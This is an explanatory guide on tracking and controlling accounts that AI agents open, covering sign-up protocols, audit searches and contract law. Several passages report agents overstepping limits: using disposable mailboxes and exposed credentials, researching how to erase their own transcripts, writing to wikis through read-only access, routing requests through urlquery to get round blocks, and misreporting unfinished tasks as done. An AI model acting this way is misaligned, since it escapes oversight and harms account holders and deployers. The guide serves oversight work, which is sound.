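An agent with open web access can sign up with a mailbox outside the deployer's domain. Some of OpenAI's agents used disposable email services, and the deployer's domain receives no mail from accounts opened that way. Blocking known providers of temporary mail helps, but new ones appear, and an agent may also find a mailbox in an account the user has left logged in. Forcing every sign-up through the tool protects better than any blocklist, but the deployer still has to compare the register with other evidence from time to time.

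Some services let an agent open an unclaimed account or request a key with a single command and no email address. These sign-ups leave no record in the mail domain or on the card, so the deployer can count only on the register entry and the saved claim link. The tool therefore has to treat a request for a key as a sign-up even when there is no form.

Someone who sees thirty approval requests a day, nearly all harmless, will probably stop reading them. Product settings can have a similar effect. Anthropic's side panel, for example, offers "Allow all for this website" beside approval for a single action. Its ban on creating accounts still applies after that choice, but a deployer that builds its own agent with a similar button has no such ban unless it adds one. Moving common services to the permitted list leaves fewer requests to review. Each remaining request can state the service, the cost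 and the end date, so that the person knows what they are approving or refusing.

Approval can also come from the wrong person. The agent that reset its mail asked twice before doing so, but the researcher who said yes had no authority over it. A sign-up tool should therefore accept approval only from the owner named in the register, through a channel that outsiders cannot write to.

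## Sign-up protocols built for agents

A sign-up tool like the one just described must still complete a web form designed for a person who can read the page, open an email and answer a second login check. OAuth has a similar limitation because its usual flow sends someone to a web page to grant permission. Chatterjee and colleagues call this annoying when a developer sits next to the agent and "a hard stop" when the agent works in the background.

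In 2026 several companies published sign-up routes that an agent can complete with web requests or a single command. WorkOS released auth.md on 21 May as an open protocol that any service can adopt. Stripe Projects lets an agent open accounts at many services through one Stripe login. Cloudflare and the database companies Neon and Prisma also offer accounts that start without an owner and expire after a set time. The benefit to a deployer depends on what the service records and who can cut off access afterwards.

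### How an agent finds the instructions

An auth.md file is a text file at the root of a service's website. The service writes it in plain prose for a language model to read, and lists the registration routes it accepts, the permissions it offers, and links to its prices and terms. WorkOS's *For apps*, a guide for services, pairs the text with data files that ordinary programs can read. Under the June 2026 version, the agent in the rainfall example would go through these steps:

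1. The agent requests the figures. The server refuses with code 401 and adds a link to a data file about the service.
2. The agent opens that file and finds the address of the service's login server.
3. The agent fetches a second data file from the login server. It lists the accepted routes and the addresses for registering, claiming and revoking.
4. The agent chooses a route and sends a registration request.

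An agent may also find the text file through a web search and start from there. Either way, it is following instructions that an outsider wrote. In *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform*, Stripe warns companies that build on its sign-up system to treat the descriptions in its catalogue as untrusted data that must never trigger a request or bypass an approval. The same caution makes sense for an auth.md file.

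Every route gives the agent an identity assertion, a statement, signed by the service, that identifies the registration. The agent exchanges the assertion for an access token, which lasts an hour in WorkOS's examples, and exchanges it again when the token expires. WorkOS tells services never to issue refresh tokens, but the assertion works much like one, because anyone who copies it can keep getting new access tokens until it expires.

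### An ID-JAG from the agent's provider

An ID-JAG (Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant) is a signed statement in which an identity provider confirms the identity of an agent's user to one service. In auth.md, the identity provider is the agent provider, the company whose agent the user has logged in to. According to WorkOS's *For agent providers*, the statement contains the provider's address, an identifier for the user, the name of the receiving service, a verified email address or phone number, and the time of the user's last login. It expires after five minutes and has a unique number so that the service can reject a second use.

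The agent asks the user for consent, obtains the ID-JAG and sends it to the service. The service checks that the provider is on its list of trusted providers and that the signature is genuine, then looks for the user. If the same provider has already vouched for this user, the service goes straight to the linked account. If only the email address matches an existing account, the user has to log in at the service and confirm the link. Otherwise, any trusted provider could take over a person's account by signing a statement that contains their email address.

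If no account matches, the service can create one immediately, without a form or a confirmation email. The consent question in the agent provider's app may then be a person's only chance to notice that the agent is signing its user up.

This is of limited use to unattended agents. By default, a service should refuse an ID-JAG if the user last logged in to the agent provider more than an hour earlier, so an agent that needs an account on a new service overnight would have to wait for its user to log in again.

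### An email address confirmed with a code

When no agent provider can vouch for the user, the agent can send the service the user's email address instead. The service replies with a six-digit code and a link. The agent passes both to the user, who opens the link, logs in to the service under that address and enters the code on the service's page. The agent checks back every few seconds and gets no access until the user has finished. The code normally expires after ten minutes.

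At launch, the code went the other way, from the user to the agent. On 22 May WorkOS's *auth.md*, the protocol's public repository, described a service that emailed the user a link to a page showing the code, which the user then read to the agent. In September, users of WorkOS's hosted version, which is for services that don't want to build their own, were still reading the code to the agent, according to WorkOS's *Agent Registration*.

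Under the June design, the service no longer emails a code, so the task's mailbox may receive nothing, and a deployer that watches its mail domain for new accounts may miss some. Users also need to know that they should type in a code only if their own agent gave it to them. Otherwise, someone could start a registration with a stranger's email address, persuade the stranger to type in the code, and gain access to the stranger's account.

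### Anonymous registration, claimed later

An agent can also register without naming anyone, which creates an unclaimed account. The service immediately returns an identity assertion, usually with narrow permissions such as reading but not writing. It also returns a claim token, a secret the agent can later use to start handing the account over to a person. To do this, the agent sends the token and the user's email address, the user confirms with a code as before, and the agent receives a new assertion with wider permissions.

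Once a claim has started, only the person with the email address entered for it can finish it, so a stranger who intercepts the code cannot use it. But anyone who holds the claim token can start a claim and enter any address they choose.

WorkOS's guide is inconsistent about old tokens. It tells services to revoke the access tokens an agent obtained before the account was claimed, but it also warns that anyone who copied such a token keeps access afterwards, with the wider permissions the claim grants. The warning fits the launch design, in which the service upgraded the agent's existing API key, so it may be left over from that design. A deployer can't see which design a service follows, so it is safer to replace the credentials after claiming an account.

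For its hosted version, WorkOS recommends anonymous registration when an organisation owns the data. When individual users own the data, it advises services to accept only registrations that a user has confirmed.

### Records and revocation on each route

| Route | What the service records | What the agent holds | Who can cut off access | What is left if nobody claims it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID-JAG | The agent provider, its identifier for the user, and a verified email address or phone number | An identity assertion and access tokens | The agent provider at the user's request, or the service | Does not arise, because the account has an owner from the start |
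| Email and code | The email address, then the user who confirmed it | A claim token, then an assertion and access tokens | The service | An expired registration with the email address in it, and no working credential |
| Anonymous | A registration number and a mark that an agent created it | A claim token, an assertion and access tokens with narrow permissions | The service | An expired registration, plus anything the agent created until the service deletes it |

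WorkOS lets each service decide how long an anonymous registration lasts. It asks the service to mark the registration as expired when the time is up, but does not require it to delete what the agent made.

On all three routes, the agent or an administrator can also revoke a single access token, but the identity assertion remains valid and the agent can exchange it for a new token. A deployer that revokes the token at the end of a task therefore does not end access if a copy of the assertion survives.

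On the ID-JAG route, the user can withdraw permission in the agent provider's app. The provider then sends the service a signed notice, and the service cancels the assertion and every credential that came from it. WorkOS describes no equivalent notice for the other two routes, so users there depend on the service's settings page or support desk. The signed notice does not close the account, so an account that the service created for a new user remains after the last credential stops working.

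The service's log may be more useful to a deployer than the agent's own records. WorkOS recommends that services log every registration, token and claim, along with IP addresses. For an ID-JAG, it recommends also logging the agent platform and the chat identifier, if the agent provider supplied them. A deployer could use the chat identifier to trace an account to the conversation in which an agent opened it, but providers can omit it.

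### Stripe Projects

Stripe Projects relies on a login that the user already has. Cloudflare (2026) explained the process when it joined:

1. A person installs Stripe's command-line tool, logs in to Stripe and starts a project.
2. The agent requests a catalogue of services and chooses one that fits the task.
3. The agent runs a command to add the service, and Stripe vouches for the person's identity.
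4. If the person's email address already has a Cloudflare account, the person sees an ordinary OAuth page and grants access. If not, Cloudflare creates an account without showing a sign-up page.
5. Cloudflare returns credentials, which the tool stores for the agent to use.
6. For anything that costs money, Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token, and Cloudflare charges against it.

The name on the account therefore depends on the Stripe login, which may have happened weeks before the task. A deployer that wants accounts in the organisation's name should log in to Stripe with an address the organisation controls. Stripe's terms largely exclude private users, because they require users to act as a business, developer or professional and not for household purposes.

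Cloudflare says that a human must accept its terms of service, but Stripe's tool has a switch that accepts a service's terms without asking. Stripe's command reference shows the switch in an example meant for unattended use, and under Stripe's terms, deciding to add a service counts as acceptance. A person may therefore have only let the agent run the tool. A deployer that wants somebody to read the terms has to block the switch.

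The tool keeps an encrypted copy of each credential but also writes it in plain text to a settings file in the project folder. Stripe restricts the file to the user who owns it, which protects it from other people on the machine but not from an agent running under the same user. This is less secure than a vault whose contents the agent cannot read.

Stripe's default limit is $100 a month for each service, so spending across the whole catalogue could in principle exceed $6,000 a month. The default may vary, since Kernel, which rents out browsers for agents, says it is often $50. At Prisma, Stripe's limit blocks any plan upgrade that would exceed it, and charges for extra use count towards the same limit. A deployer can set a low general limit and raise it only for services on its permitted list. Stripe cautions that a limit controls only payments, and that developers shouldn't assume a service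 will delete anything, or keep running, once spending reaches the limit.

Installing the tool also gives the agent instructions from Stripe to open accounts for listed services through the catalogue rather than send the user to sign up by hand. These instructions conflict with a rule that the agent must ask first. The catalogue also includes an email service, AgentMail, where an agent could get a mailbox outside the deployer's domain and use it to register elsewhere. A deployer's own sign-up tool should therefore intercept Stripe's commands as well as web forms.

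Companies that want to build the same process into their own products can apply to use Stripe's Provisioning API, which was in private preview in November 2026. Stripe tells them to get fresh approval before each new connection or purchase, and to save the intended change before sending the request. Saving the change first has the same purpose as writing an entry in the account register before sign-up. A request can time out after the service has acted on it, and the preview has no way to repeat the request without risking a duplicate.

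### Accounts that delete themselves

Some services skip the question of ownership until somebody wants to keep the result.

| Service | What the agent gets | When the service deletes it | How a person keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | A live website or program, with up to 100 MB of database storage | After 60 minutes | Logs in and completes the claim before the deadline |
| Neon | A database project with 100 MB of storage and 1 GB of data transfer | After 72 hours | Claims it with a code that lasts 15 minutes |
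| Prisma | A database | After 72 hours | Claims it with a free account |

Cloudflare (2026) introduced temporary accounts for agents on 19 June. If nobody has logged in when an agent runs the company's Wrangler tool, the tool prints a message naming the option for a temporary account, and the agent tries again with that option. Simon Willison had GPT-5.5 build a small test application and reported that the temporary deployment worked as advertised.

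The tool also prints a notice that continuing means accepting Cloudflare's terms, so the agent accepts them by continuing. Cloudflare's *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)*, however, requires platforms that create these accounts from their own servers to get the user's acceptance first. The guide also warns that anyone with the claim link can take ownership of the account. The link usually ends up in the agent's answer or a log, and Prisma's tool can write its claim link to a project's settings file alongside the database address. Anyone who can read those places before the deadline can take over the account and its data.

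Neon deals with leaked passwords by replacing the database password and revoking earlier access tokens during a claim. But the old password stops working as soon as the person continues to Neon's site. If they don't accept the transfer within 15 minutes, the agent's program stays cut off from its database until someone obtains a new code and finishes the claim.

Automatic deletion works less well when the result matters and nobody is around, because an hour is short for an agent that works overnight. Deleting the account also doesn't necessarily stop the agent's activity. An agent still running when its temporary Cloudflare account lapses can run the same command to get another, subject to Cloudflare's rate limits.

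### A known owner, and the objections

The best argument for these protocols is that they link an account to a person who can be found. With an ID-JAG or a Stripe login, the service has a verified contact from the start, which RubyGems lacked when thousands of accounts appeared. The agent gets a credential with stated permissions, and someone other than the agent can cancel it. The strength of the link varies, though. NHI Mgmt Group notes in an analysis of auth.md that a provider vouching for the user at registration gives a different level of assurance than a person claiming the account later.

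One fair objection to easier sign-up is that it invites mass registration. WorkOS suggests that services accept no more than 5 anonymous registrations an hour from one internet address and 100 an hour overall. At that limit, a service could still gain 2,400 unclaimed accounts a day, and twenty addresses could use up the hourly allowance and block other anonymous sign-ups. Cloudflare also makes each newcomer's computer do a long calculation, which in its published example has 16 million steps that must run one after another. This limits how fast one machine can register accounts, but someone with many machines can run many calculations at the same time.

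The protocols also help only with agents that use them. The agents at RubyGems were trying to publish packages, and WorkOS advises services to withhold sensitive operations from unclaimed accounts, so an agent in the same position would still have had a reason to fill in the ordinary sign-up form.

Anonymous accounts generally involve no payment, so runaway spending is a smaller worry for them than for Stripe Projects, where one login gives access to dozens of paid services, each with its own limit.

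Dependence on one identity provider is the hardest objection to answer, because the benefit comes from the same concentration. A user who signs up everywhere through one agent provider can see and revoke everything in one place, but WorkOS warns that an attacker who compromises a trusted provider also compromises every account linked through it. The service requires a login only when the account is first linked, and after that it accepts the provider's signature. Stripe's terms allow it to end a user's access to Projects at any time without notice, and to drop a service from the catalogue even if this affects existing accounts. Unlinking is also incomplete, because when a platform removes a connection, Stripe stops tracking it, but the resources remain and the service may not have revoked its tokens. A deployer should therefore check that it can log in to each service directly, and it still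 needs its own account register, particularly if it runs agents from more than one provider.

### Adoption by December 2026

The companies don't report in their announcements what share of sign-ups agents make. The closest numbers are Stripe's own counts, which Banna, who leads the product at Stripe, reports in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*. Agents make 70% of the requests for API resources through Stripe's command-line tool and account for nearly 40% of the traffic to its documentation. These figures count requests and page visits, and one agent can produce thousands of those without opening an account.

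Stripe Projects listed 49 services when Banna wrote and more than 60 in late November. Stripe has not published how many accounts agents have opened through it.

auth.md has fewer confirmed users. Cloudflare worked with WorkOS on the launch, and Neon built its temporary projects on the anonymous route. WorkOS's hosted version still required a request to the company in September, and it offered the anonymous and email routes but not the ID-JAG one. WorkOS names OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor as the kind of company that could issue ID-JAGs, which is not evidence that any of them does so for auth.md.

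Counting auth.md files would overstate adoption, because a site can publish one without supporting agent registration. Have I Been Pwned, a site where people check whether their data has leaked, states in its *auth.md* that it does not support anonymous registration, email claims, or ID-JAGs. The file gives agents instructions for connecting through standard OAuth, which still requires a person to approve the connection in a browser.

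## Finding the accounts an agent has opened

Few services had adopted the new sign-up protocols by December 2026, so a deployer usually has no central list of the accounts its agents have opened. Its own register lists only accounts opened through its sign-up tool. An agent that registered another way will have left traces in other records, such as mail, network logs and card statements.

The deployer should first check the records that describe a sign-up most directly, and leave until last those that depend on someone else noticing the account. It can compare each account it finds with the register and add any that are missing.

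### The agent's transcript

A transcript is the stored record of a run. It contains the text the model produced, its tool calls (each command it ran or page it opened), and their results. A sign-up through a web form usually appears as a series of calls that open a page, type an email address and a password, and click a button, while a sign-up from the command line may take up a single line.

Obvious terms to search for in the agent's tool calls and their results are "sign up", "register", "verify", "trial", "API key" and "claim". Listing every site where the agent typed an email address or received a long random string catches more, because it doesn't depend on wording.

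In a long run, the agent's software often replaces the early part of the transcript with a summary that may leave out the sign-up, so the deployer needs the full original. If the agent wrote a script and ran it, the transcript contains the script and whatever it printed, which may not mention a registration. An agent can also hand part of its task to a second agent, whose calls go into a separate transcript. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call for an auditable chain of actions with one entry for each handoff between agents. With such entries, a deployer would know that a second transcript exists.

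The deployer should also keep transcripts where the agent cannot write to them. During their July attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents extensively researched how to alter or delete their own transcripts, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### Asking the agent

If the agent's session is still open, the deployer should ask it which accounts it opened. Asking takes seconds and may reveal a service that no search term would have caught, or where the agent saved a key.

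The search should continue even if the agent says it has opened no accounts, because a language model composes its answer from the text in front of it. If the software has dropped the page on which the agent registered, the agent may leave that account out or guess. A new session has no record of the sign-up unless the agent's memory notes mention it. Agents can also be wrong about their own work. In the trial by Shapira and colleagues, some agents reported unfinished tasks as finished.

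It helps to ask the agent for the service, the address used, the time and the location of the credential, because the deployer can check each against other records. The deployer should first remove the agent's ability to change anything. Otherwise the agent may take the question as a request to tidy up, and delete messages or keys that the search needs.

### Egress logs

An egress log records the connections an agent's machine made to the internet. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a basic log holds the name of the site, the time and the amount of data. In the rainfall example, it would show that the agent contacted the weather vendor but not that it registered there.

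A deployer can learn much more by routing the agent's traffic through a proxy, a server that decrypts and records each request before passing it on. The deployer can then search the records for web addresses that contain "signup" or "register", requests for an auth.md file, and requests that carry a key or token. Requests with a key are the best evidence, because services normally issue keys to accounts. If a service received a key but isn't in the register, the deployer needs to find out why.

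Without a proxy, the deployer has to look for connections that tend to accompany a sign-up, such as those to disposable email providers or companies that supply "prove you are human" tests. Repeated connections to the same unfamiliar service over several days are also worth checking.

A search for accounts should cover GET requests, which browsers normally use to fetch a page, as well as POST requests, which they normally use to submit a form. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes agents that posted to DseWiki through GET requests, although their task allowed them to read the web but not to write to it. A GET request with a long piece of text in its address is therefore worth checking.

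An egress log also misses what another company's computer does on the agent's behalf. If the agent rents a browser from a hosting company, the log shows a connection to that company but not the sign-up page that the browser then opens. Services not meant for this can have the same effect. Cable and colleagues describe an agent that wanted Thai drug-enforcement statistics in March. It requested them directly, then tried a service that converts web pages into text, and finally packed a small program into a web address that it submitted to urlquery. The agent's own log would have recorded the last step as a visit to urlquery.

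### The mailbox

Most services that ask for an email address send a confirmation link or a welcome message within minutes. The simplest search lists the first message from each new sender to the address made for the task. This works better than searching for "welcome" or "verify your email", because wording and language vary. The search should include spam and deleted items. If the agent permanently deleted a message, the mail server's delivery log may still contain the sender and the time.

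Later messages can also reveal an account, because a service that sent nothing at sign-up may write months afterwards about new terms, an expiring trial or an unpaid bill. Some services confirm sign-ups by text message or phone call instead of email, so any phone number the agent could use needs the same check.

When an agent signs up for a service in the user's name, the confirmation message may go to the user's personal mailbox, which the deployer may have no right to search. The deployer can give the user the dates of the task and ask them to look for messages from unfamiliar senders.

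A mail search misses accounts opened with a disposable mailbox or with no address at all, and it can miss some opened through auth.md.

### The vault and a scan for keys

A vault entry with no matching line in the register probably points to an unrecorded account. Agents also leave credentials in settings files, scripts, command histories, memory notes and answers to the user. Scanning software looks for the fixed prefixes that some services put on their keys, and for strings too random to be words. A prefix identifies the service, and a web address next to a random string often does too. The agent's browser profile is also worth saving, because its cookies (small files that keep a visitor logged in) show which sites the agent was logged in to.

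In a large organisation, such a scan will find many keys unrelated to sign-ups. According to Kurtz and Krawiecka, machine identities, such as service accounts and API tokens, outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1. Limiting the scan to files that changed while the agent was running, in folders it could write to, excludes most of the unrelated keys.

A key in the agent's files doesn't prove that the agent opened the account. OpenAI found that in a few cases its models had used publicly exposed credentials to get into existing accounts, including four accounts on four services during the Hugging Face incident. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that agents that appear to have been OpenAI's also collected exposed keys and used them to query an FBI crime statistics site. Logging in to see whose account a key opens could be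 another unauthorised use, so the deployer should first check the transcript to find out where the agent got the key.

The scan finds nothing if the agent typed a password once and never saved it, or if the deployer wiped the machine without keeping a copy.

### Card statements and single sign-on logs

A card charge shows the name of the merchant, or sometimes of a payment company or parent firm. Besides ordinary charges, the deployer should look for refused payments and for tiny or zero-value authorisations, which services use to check that a card is real. These may be missing from the monthly statement, but the card issuer can usually supply them. For Stripe Projects, the deployer should check the linked Stripe account. Free accounts leave no payment trace, and a free trial may leave only the authorisation until the first bill.

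Single sign-on lets a person use one login, often from Google or Microsoft, for many services. If an agent works in a browser where the user is already logged in, it can open an account by clicking "Continue with Google" without typing an address or password. The organisation's login system normally records when a user first connects to a service and which permissions the user granted, so the deployer can look for first connections made while the agent was running. These logs don't include accounts with their own password or key. If the agent used someone's personal Google account, the connection appears in that person's settings and not in the organisation's logs.

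### Notices from services and outsiders

Deployers learn of some accounts only when somebody else reports them. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) describes how OpenAI was notifying organisations whose systems its agents might have affected, while the research organisation Transluce found public traces of the agents on government websites and reported them to OpenAI. Some of the activity Transluce found could not clearly be attributed to OpenAI, so a deployer that receives such a report still has to check it against its own logs.

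A service can warn a deployer only if it knows who the deployer is. If an agent has used an invented name, any warning will go to the agent's mailbox. A deployer can make itself easier to reach by publishing an address for complaints about its agents and having a person read what arrives. That person should be wary of notices that ask for a key or contain a login link, which could come from a fraudster. It is safer to look up the service's contact details independently.

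### Estimating how many accounts the search missed

A deployer can use two imperfect searches to estimate how many accounts both missed. Suppose a mail search finds 40 accounts and the egress logs show 30, with 24 in both. The deployer then knows of 46 accounts (40 + 30 − 24).

The mail search found 24 of the 30 accounts in the egress logs, or 80%. If it found 80% of all the accounts as well, then its 40 accounts are 80% of the total, and the total is 50:

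40 × 30 / 24 = 50

About 4 accounts are therefore missing from both lists. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch and count how many marked fish are in the next.

The estimate is imprecise because the counts are small. Its standard error is a little under 3, so any total from the 46 known accounts to about 55 would be consistent with these counts. The estimate also depends heavily on the 6 accounts that appear only in the egress logs. If the agent visited those 6 websites but never registered, the mail search would have found every account in the logs, and the estimate of missing accounts would fall to zero. Failing to match accounts that appear in both sources raises the estimate. If 4 of the 24 shared accounts went unrecognised because the mail came from a billing company, the overlap would be 20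 and the estimated total 60, with 10 missing. The deployer should check both lists by hand before calculating the estimate, and use only a period that both sources cover.

The method assumes the sources are independent, meaning an account is equally likely to appear in the egress logs whether or not it appears in the mail search. This is often false in practice, because the way the agent signed up affects whether the account appears in each source.

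| How the agent signed up | Mail search | Egress log | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web form, with the task's own address | Finds it | Finds it | Vault |
| Web form in a rented browser, with the task's own address | Finds it | Shows only the browser company | Transcript |
| Command line, with no email address | Misses it | Finds it | Scan for keys |
| Rented browser, with a disposable mailbox | Misses it | Shows only the browser company | Transcript, public web |
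| New key inside the user's existing account | Finds it only if the service sends a notice | Shows a familiar site | Scan for keys, the account's settings page |

If many sign-ups come from the second and third rows, the overlap is small and the estimate is too high. Sign-ups from the fourth row are more dangerous because they don't affect the calculation. If the agent also opened 15 accounts in a rented browser with disposable mailboxes, the true total is 65, but the two searches still find 40 and 30 accounts with 24 in common. The formula still gives 50, which implies that the searches missed 4 accounts when they actually missed 19. It is safest to treat the estimate as a minimum unless there is a reason to think the overlap is unusually small.

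A third source can help check how complete the list is. If a scan for keys finds 10 accounts and only 7 of them are among the 46, the list looks about 70% complete, which suggests a total of about 66. The deployer can also test its search by having an agent open ten harmless accounts through different routes, then asking a colleague who doesn't know the list to find them. This shows what the search misses, but only for the routes that somebody thought to include.

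### Searching the public web

Accounts missing from the deployer's records may still be findable from public traces. Volunteers searched for such traces in September 2026. After collusion.wiki published the DseWiki posts, the German AI researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller gave them to an AI agent and told it to search for the odd names and repeated phrases they contained. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reported that a group he belongs to had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Other investigators matched identical strings, similar usernames and questions on the same obscure topics, such as cancer rates in Iowa. Some traced activity to internet addresses at Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses.

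Satter and Seetharaman report in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that one researcher counted 18 new sites, while Sydney Von Arx, whose group had found the wiki activity, counted 23. Von Arx said, "We have no idea how much is out there." Most investigators found the same core set of sites, but that is weak evidence that the list was nearly complete, because many of them had started from the same wiki posts and were likely to miss the same sites.

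A deployer has a large advantage over these volunteers because it already knows what its agents were asked to do. It can search for:

- the names its agents used and the addresses on its agent mail domain
- unusual phrases from the task or the transcript
- the agents' internet addresses, on sites that publish visitor or edit logs

Package registries, code-hosting sites, old wikis, text-sharing sites, link shorteners and public scan reports are good places to look. The deployer shouldn't paste a live key or a customer's details into a search engine, because that sends them to another company.

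Deleted pages sometimes survive in a site's edit history. DseWiki kept only edits of more than 64 characters, and a related wiki kept only those of more than 100, so some deleted posts are permanently lost. Searching can also leave traces. The wiki publicly records visitors' internet addresses, and collusion.wiki's timeline uses those records to show that 33 addresses related to OpenAI visited on 26 June.

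Searches for an agent's accounts often return false matches. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) traced a group of agents to the Chinese company Tencent's cloud platform. Some of the agents called themselves Claude, the name of Anthropic's model, but the researchers think they were probably mistaken. A search for "Claude" could therefore lead Anthropic to unrelated accounts. Searching for a company's name would also miss many real matches, since roughly half the names on DseWiki did not point to OpenAI. An internet address at a large cloud company is weak evidence by itself because many customers use the same provider.

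People can also plant posts. Anyone can download all the DseWiki messages from collusion.wiki and imitate them, so a matching post that first appeared after 4 September is weaker evidence than an earlier one. A planted post might be a joke or an attempt to blame a company, or it might contain instructions aimed at any agent that reads it. Any agent the deployer uses for the search should therefore have no credentials and no way to post.

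The best way for a deployer to confirm that one of its agents opened a public profile is to check the profile against private records. If the profile appeared at 14:05, a transcript or egress log should show one of the deployer's agents active on that site, or on a relay, at about that time. Without such a record, the deployer should list the profile as unconfirmed and leave it alone.

### How long to keep the records, and when to search again

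The 2026 cases suggest that keeping logs for three months is not enough. Agents first wrote to DseWiki on 24 May, but outsiders found the activity only in late August, according to Reuters, and published it on 4 September. A deployer that kept logs for 90 days and learned of the activity from that publication would have had no logs from before 6 June. The oldest urlquery activity that Cable and colleagues reported in late September was more than six months old.

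Thirteen months is a sensible minimum for keeping records, because it covers an annual subscription's first renewal and the card statement that follows. Keeping every transcript for that long is expensive, and transcripts can contain personal data and working keys. One compromise is to keep full transcripts for six months and a smaller extract for thirteen. The extract would list each site the agent contacted, with the time, the task, and any address or username it entered, but should contain no passwords or keys. Once the deployer suspects a problem, it should suspend automatic deletion for the agents involved.

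A single search isn't enough, as bills and notices arrive late and new reports reveal new places to look. A reasonable schedule for a deployer with regular sign-ups would be:

| When | What to do | Why then |
|---|---|---|
| Before stopping an agent | Ask it about accounts; save its transcript, files and browser profile | They may disappear with the machine |
| Within an hour of the end of a task | Search the transcript, mailbox and files, including for claim links | Cloudflare deletes an unclaimed account after 60 minutes |
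| Every week | List new senders across the agent mail domain | Some services write only after a delay |
| Every month | Check card records, sign-on logs and egress logs, and repeat the two-source estimate | Trials turn into paid plans |
| Every three months, and after any published incident | Search the public web | New reports supply new names, phrases and sites |
| Thirteen months after the task | Check mail and card records again | Annual plans renew |

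A deployer with one agent and a handful of tasks can skip the estimate, which isn't very informative with only a few accounts. They can also do the weekly and monthly checks together in a few minutes.

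## Who holds the account in law

A deployer can have a reliable list of the accounts its agents opened and still not know which ones it legally holds. The account holder owes the charges, so a deployer should know whether it is the holder before it pays or refuses a bill.

Who legally holds an account that an AI agent opens depends mostly on ordinary contract law, which differs between countries. The United States has had statutes on contracts made by software since about 2000. Lawmakers wrote them with ordering systems in mind, and the statutes do not directly cover a program that registers for a service nobody told it to use.

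### Whether software can accept terms

A contract requires both sides to agree. If the rainfall agent ticks "I agree" on the weather vendor's form and nobody at the deployer reads the terms, the deployer might argue that it never agreed.

In the United States, that argument fails if it rests only on the absence of a person. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a 1999 model statute that nearly every state has adopted. Its term "electronic agent" covers any program that acts without human review, from a simple ordering script to an AI agent. Section 14, which West Virginia enacted as *Automated transaction*, allows the two sides' programs to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The vendor's sign-up page is usually a program too, so a contract can form without a person on either side.

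Section 14 leaves open whom the contract binds. Under section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person", and a party can prove this in any way, including by showing that a security check worked. The drafters' official comment treats an electronic agent's acts as its user's own, and gives the example of a computer that a business has programmed to order goods when stock information falls within set limits.

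The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, in the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* chapter. A court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent took part, if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress did not define when an action is attributable. It also let states replace this part of the federal act with UETA, so attribution usually depends on section 9 of UETA and ordinary state law.

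According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), anyone who wants to enforce an online contract, such as a service seeking payment, must prove that the parties formed it, and an electronic signature counts only if someone made it with intent to agree. The service can easily link the click that accepted the terms to the deployer if the agent used the deployer's mail domain and card, but it may have only an IP address if the agent gave a disposable email address and no card.

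The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). It has legal force only where a country enacts it, but it deals with AI more directly than the American statutes do because it expressly covers systems whose output nobody can fully predict. Article 5 resembles section 14 of UETA. Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose act a program's action was, that procedure applies. Otherwise the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".

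In Stripe Projects, adding a service counts as accepting its terms, which is one way the first step could work. Under the guide to the Model Law, the rules of a third party's platform count as an agreed procedure if both sides have assented to them. There is no such agreement when an agent registers through an ordinary web form.

### Why the agent cannot be the holder

Only a person can be a party to a contract, and in law "person" means a human being, a company or another body with legal capacity. UETA's definition lists individuals, corporations, partnerships, governments and similar entities, but not programs. The drafters' comment describes an electronic agent as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. The UNCITRAL guide likewise treats automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality.

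Agency law has the same gap. It defines an agent as a person who acts for another person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of US agency law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so an AI agent is not a legal agent. If MJ Rathbun's GitHub account has a holder, it is the AI agent's anonymous operator.

Lawyers have long disagreed about how well existing law handles contracts that programs conclude. Kis (2004), in *Contracts and Electronic Agents*, argued that it did not provide an appropriate framework. Twenty years later, UNCITRAL's drafters assumed that it was adequate. UETA's drafters anticipated programs that would act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and their comment leaves courts free to read the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly. A court could use that freedom to excuse a deployer from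 responsibility for an agent's unexpected actions. The account would then have no legal holder, because the agent still wouldn't be a legal person.

### A sign-up that nobody ordered

If a deployer tells its agent to open an account, the contract almost certainly binds the deployer. It is less certain that a contract binds the man whose agent enrolled him in Amazon cloud services while repairing a fault.

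Attribution is the service's best argument against him. He chose to run the program, controlled what it could reach, and was better placed than Amazon to prevent the sign-up. Article 7 of the Model Law supports this view, since an unexpected outcome alone does not defeat attribution. Under the guide, the test is who has the strongest link to the action, judged by such things as who deployed the system, controlled its settings and benefited. That person need not know about each step the system took.

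The man has two replies. The first is that he used the agent to repair a fault, so he did not use it "for that purpose" if that means opening accounts. This reply is weakened by the guide's emphasis on the strongest link, because nobody else had a stronger link than he did. The second relies on the UETA comment and helps him slightly more. In the comment's stock-ordering example, the computer stays within limits its owner set, but here no owner set limits that included these services. Even so, a court would probably attribute the sign-up to him, because otherwise the service would bear the losses caused by a stranger's software.

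Instructing an AI agent not to open accounts may protect a deployer less than the deployer expects. If a human employee ignores such an instruction, the employee lacks actual authority, and the employer may escape the contract. If the agent is instead treated as a tool, it has no authority to exceed, so breaking the instruction looks like a malfunction. The owner of a malfunctioning machine usually bears the loss. Courts that compare AI agents with employees would give the instruction more weight, so the choice of comparison could decide a case.

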